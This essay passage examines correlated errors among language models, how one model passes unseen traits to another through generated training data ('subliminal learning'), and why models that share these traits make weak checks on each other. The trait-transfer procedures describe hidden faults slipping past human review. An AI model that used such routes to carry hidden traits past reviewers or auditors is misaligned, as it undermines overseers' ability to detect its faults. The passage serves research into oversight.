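*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. It used two public collections of model answers. In one, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In the other, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

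That 60% is the rate at which two models agree when both are wrong, so it can't be used in the formula as *r*, which measures how much their errors fall on the same questions. Two models that are wrong on exactly the same questions but always choose different wrong options have an *r* of 1 and an agreement rate of 0%. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are both wrong must agree, so the rate is 100% whatever *r* is. For someone comparing answers, a high *r* means that both models tend to be wrong at once, and a high agreement rate means that she often won't notice, because their wrong answers match.

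Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often in their mistakes. More accurate models did too, even after accounting for shared company and architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

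In one experiment, nine models graded other models' written answers without an answer key. Graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. One Qwen model, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test. A grader that shares a model's misconception will mark the resulting mistake as correct.

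*ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven AI systems difficult cases from real patients. All seven missed the same second fracture on a hip X-ray, and on nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option. None expressed doubt about a case it got wrong. Experts could catch the X-ray error because they knew about the fracture, but a patient who asked all seven systems would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

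### Perhaps the questions are just hard

Some of these shared errors may occur simply because the questions are hard, just as students at different schools tend to get the same hard exam questions wrong without copying from each other. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, estimated the difficulty of each question in Kim and colleagues' collections. After they adjusted for difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

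But they estimated difficulty from how well the models did. If every model has picked up the same misconception, the questions it affects will look hard, and the method will attribute the shared error to difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models didn't seem correlated. When they added other companies' models to the comparison, correlations among OpenAI's models appeared. The data can't settle which comparison is right, so somebody still has to choose the group of models and the kind of question. Measuring correlation therefore doesn't entirely avoid the generality problem.

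Researchers can partly avoid this by measuring difficulty without relying on the models they are testing. Kohli measured it by how much people disagreed about each item. This measure explained between about 13% and 34% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would have achieved.

Why two models give the same wrong answer may not matter much to a user who can't check it. Their agreement misleads her just as badly whether the question was hard or both models learned the error from the same web page. The reason matters more to someone trying to build a better panel of models, because models with different training might not share a misconception but could still get the same hard questions wrong.

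### What a new version inherits

A customer trusts a new thermometer partly because other thermometers from the same manufacturer were accurate. The manufacturer tries to make them all alike, whereas an AI company releases a new version because it wants the model to behave differently. The old version's record is therefore weaker evidence about the new one than one thermometer's record is about another.

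A company's record of updates is still some evidence about the next one. If none of the last ten updates made a model less accurate on chemistry, Laplace's rule of succession gives an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, that the next one won't either. This assumes that the next update resembles the previous ten, but a company may change its training method without announcing it.

Testers can easily put the old test questions to the new version. For questions with known answers, this gives a new record of accuracy to replace the old one. For the rest, comparing the two versions' answers gives only a lower limit on their combined errors. If the versions disagree on 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions that nobody can check, exactly one of them is wrong on each of the 200, but nobody can tell which. They agree on the other 800, but both may be wrong on any of those.

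A new generation can differ sharply from the last. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had several OpenAI models mark where failed attempts by AI agents had gone wrong. Two models from the GPT-6 generation agreed with each other far more often than either agreed with the older GPT-5.5 or o3. Some of the disagreement was noise, since the older models also gave different answers when asked again. These results are a reason not to assume that GPT-5.5's record applies to its successor. They also suggest that an older model may be a more independent check on a new one than another model from the same generation.

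### Traits that pass between models

Companies often train one model on text that another has written, and this can pass on traits that don't appear in the text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard everything except the numbers and train a "student" model on them. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before the training.

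Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model and failed when they didn't. Their explanation was roughly that giving a model a preference for cats shifts many of its parameters slightly, which also changes the numbers it tends to write. Training a student with the same starting parameters to copy those numbers shifts its parameters in similar ways, which also gives it the preference for cats.

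A shared base model may help a preference pass from teacher to student, but it may not be necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of small experiments and counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a comparison group did. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, and in 19% when they had different starting parameters and had been trained on their text in a different order. Among those successful runs, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points when the models were the same and by less than one point when they differed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between models from two different families.

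Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. In their experiments, it disappeared when they retrained all of a student model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect when retraining all parameters, though in a much smaller model.

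The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in phrases. They then trained a student model with the same base on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests, after removing any that mentioned counting letters or spelling. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%.

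These experiments suggest that a company could train a new version of a model partly on an old version's writing, have people read all of it, and still pass on a fault that nobody saw. An auditor who asked the old version to check the new one might then be relying on a model with the same fault. However, none of the experiments passed on a mistaken belief about a drug.

### Illusions that nearly everyone sees

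People also share errors in what they see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines are the same length, but the one whose ends branch outwards, like the top of a Y, looks longer. Most people see it that way, so asking ten friends which line is longer is hardly better than asking one. If shared errors disqualified AI as a basic source of belief, they would seem to disqualify eyesight too.

Language models share a bias that is something like an illusion. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 fairly small models to estimate quantities that nobody would know exactly. Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, so its answers shifted towards roughly a million. Human judgements of size shift towards the middle of the range in a similar way. Thirty answers from different models were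 worth only 1.65 independent answers.

Asking one model 30 times and averaging the answers reduced its error by only 1.7%. Three rounds of discussion between copies of a model removed 93% of their disagreement but did not noticeably reduce their shared error.

People discover the Müller-Lyer illusion by measuring the lines with a ruler. They read the ruler with the same eyes, so the check is circular if sight is the source of belief. But lining up the end of a line with a mark is a different task from judging the line's length at a glance, and the branches at the ends of the lines don't interfere with it in the same way. People can also cover the branches, and the lines then look equal.

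Sight and touch can correct each other. A stick that looks bent in water feels straight. If two boxes weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier to most people, but they can correct the mistake by reading a kitchen scale. When sight and touch agree that a cup is round, the best explanation is usually that it is round, because otherwise light and pressure would have to mislead people in matching ways. Two language models, however, may agree about a drug only because they were trained on the same papers.

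Perceptual illusions show that a source can contain widely shared errors and still deserve trust. But they support trust in AI only where people can check its answers independently, as they can check an illusion about length with a ruler. AI has one advantage over perception, which is that people can measure how often two models fail together on checkable questions, while they can't measure how often sight and touch fail together without relying on perception itself.

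### Looking for a ruler

An AI that learned from something other than text would be the closest equivalent to touch as an independent check. To check a language model's conclusion that a drug causes a rare disease, researchers could build a program that uses only hospital records, not medical papers. An error in the papers wouldn't affect the program directly, but it might affect the records if doctors who had read the papers looked for the disease more often in patients taking the drug.

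Adding weaker models is another possibility, because they make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that six strong models counted as 1.88 independent ones, and that adding five weaker models raised the figure to 3.83. But greater independence doesn't guarantee greater accuracy, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best models alone. A coin flip is independent of every AI, but it provides no information about a drug. If only the strongest models can weigh 50,000 papers, the weaker ones may be little better than coin flips on that question.

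Users could also copy the trick of covering the branches by replacing the drug's name with an invented one throughout the papers and asking again. If the model changes its conclusion, the name was influencing it. They could also reverse the results of a few hundred large studies, and if the conclusion stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on them. These tests don't need a second model that disagrees, so they could expose an error that every AI shares. But like the experiments with mirrored chessboards, they can only find faults, not rule them out, and somebody has to suspect the name before thinking of replacing it.

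Without such a test, a user can only look at *r* on questions people can check and guess its value on questions nobody can. It could well be higher on the second kind, because training has had no chance to correct shared mistakes there, and because only the most capable models can attempt those questions and their mistakes seem to be the most alike. If *r* were 0.9, a hundred models that agreed about the drug would count as about 1.1 independent models.

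A forecast that a much more powerful AI system will stay safe is even harder to check. There are no hospital records to compare it with, and changing the system's name is unlikely to reveal much. Even if every model on the market predicts that the system will stay safe, the user may learn little more than she did from the first answer.
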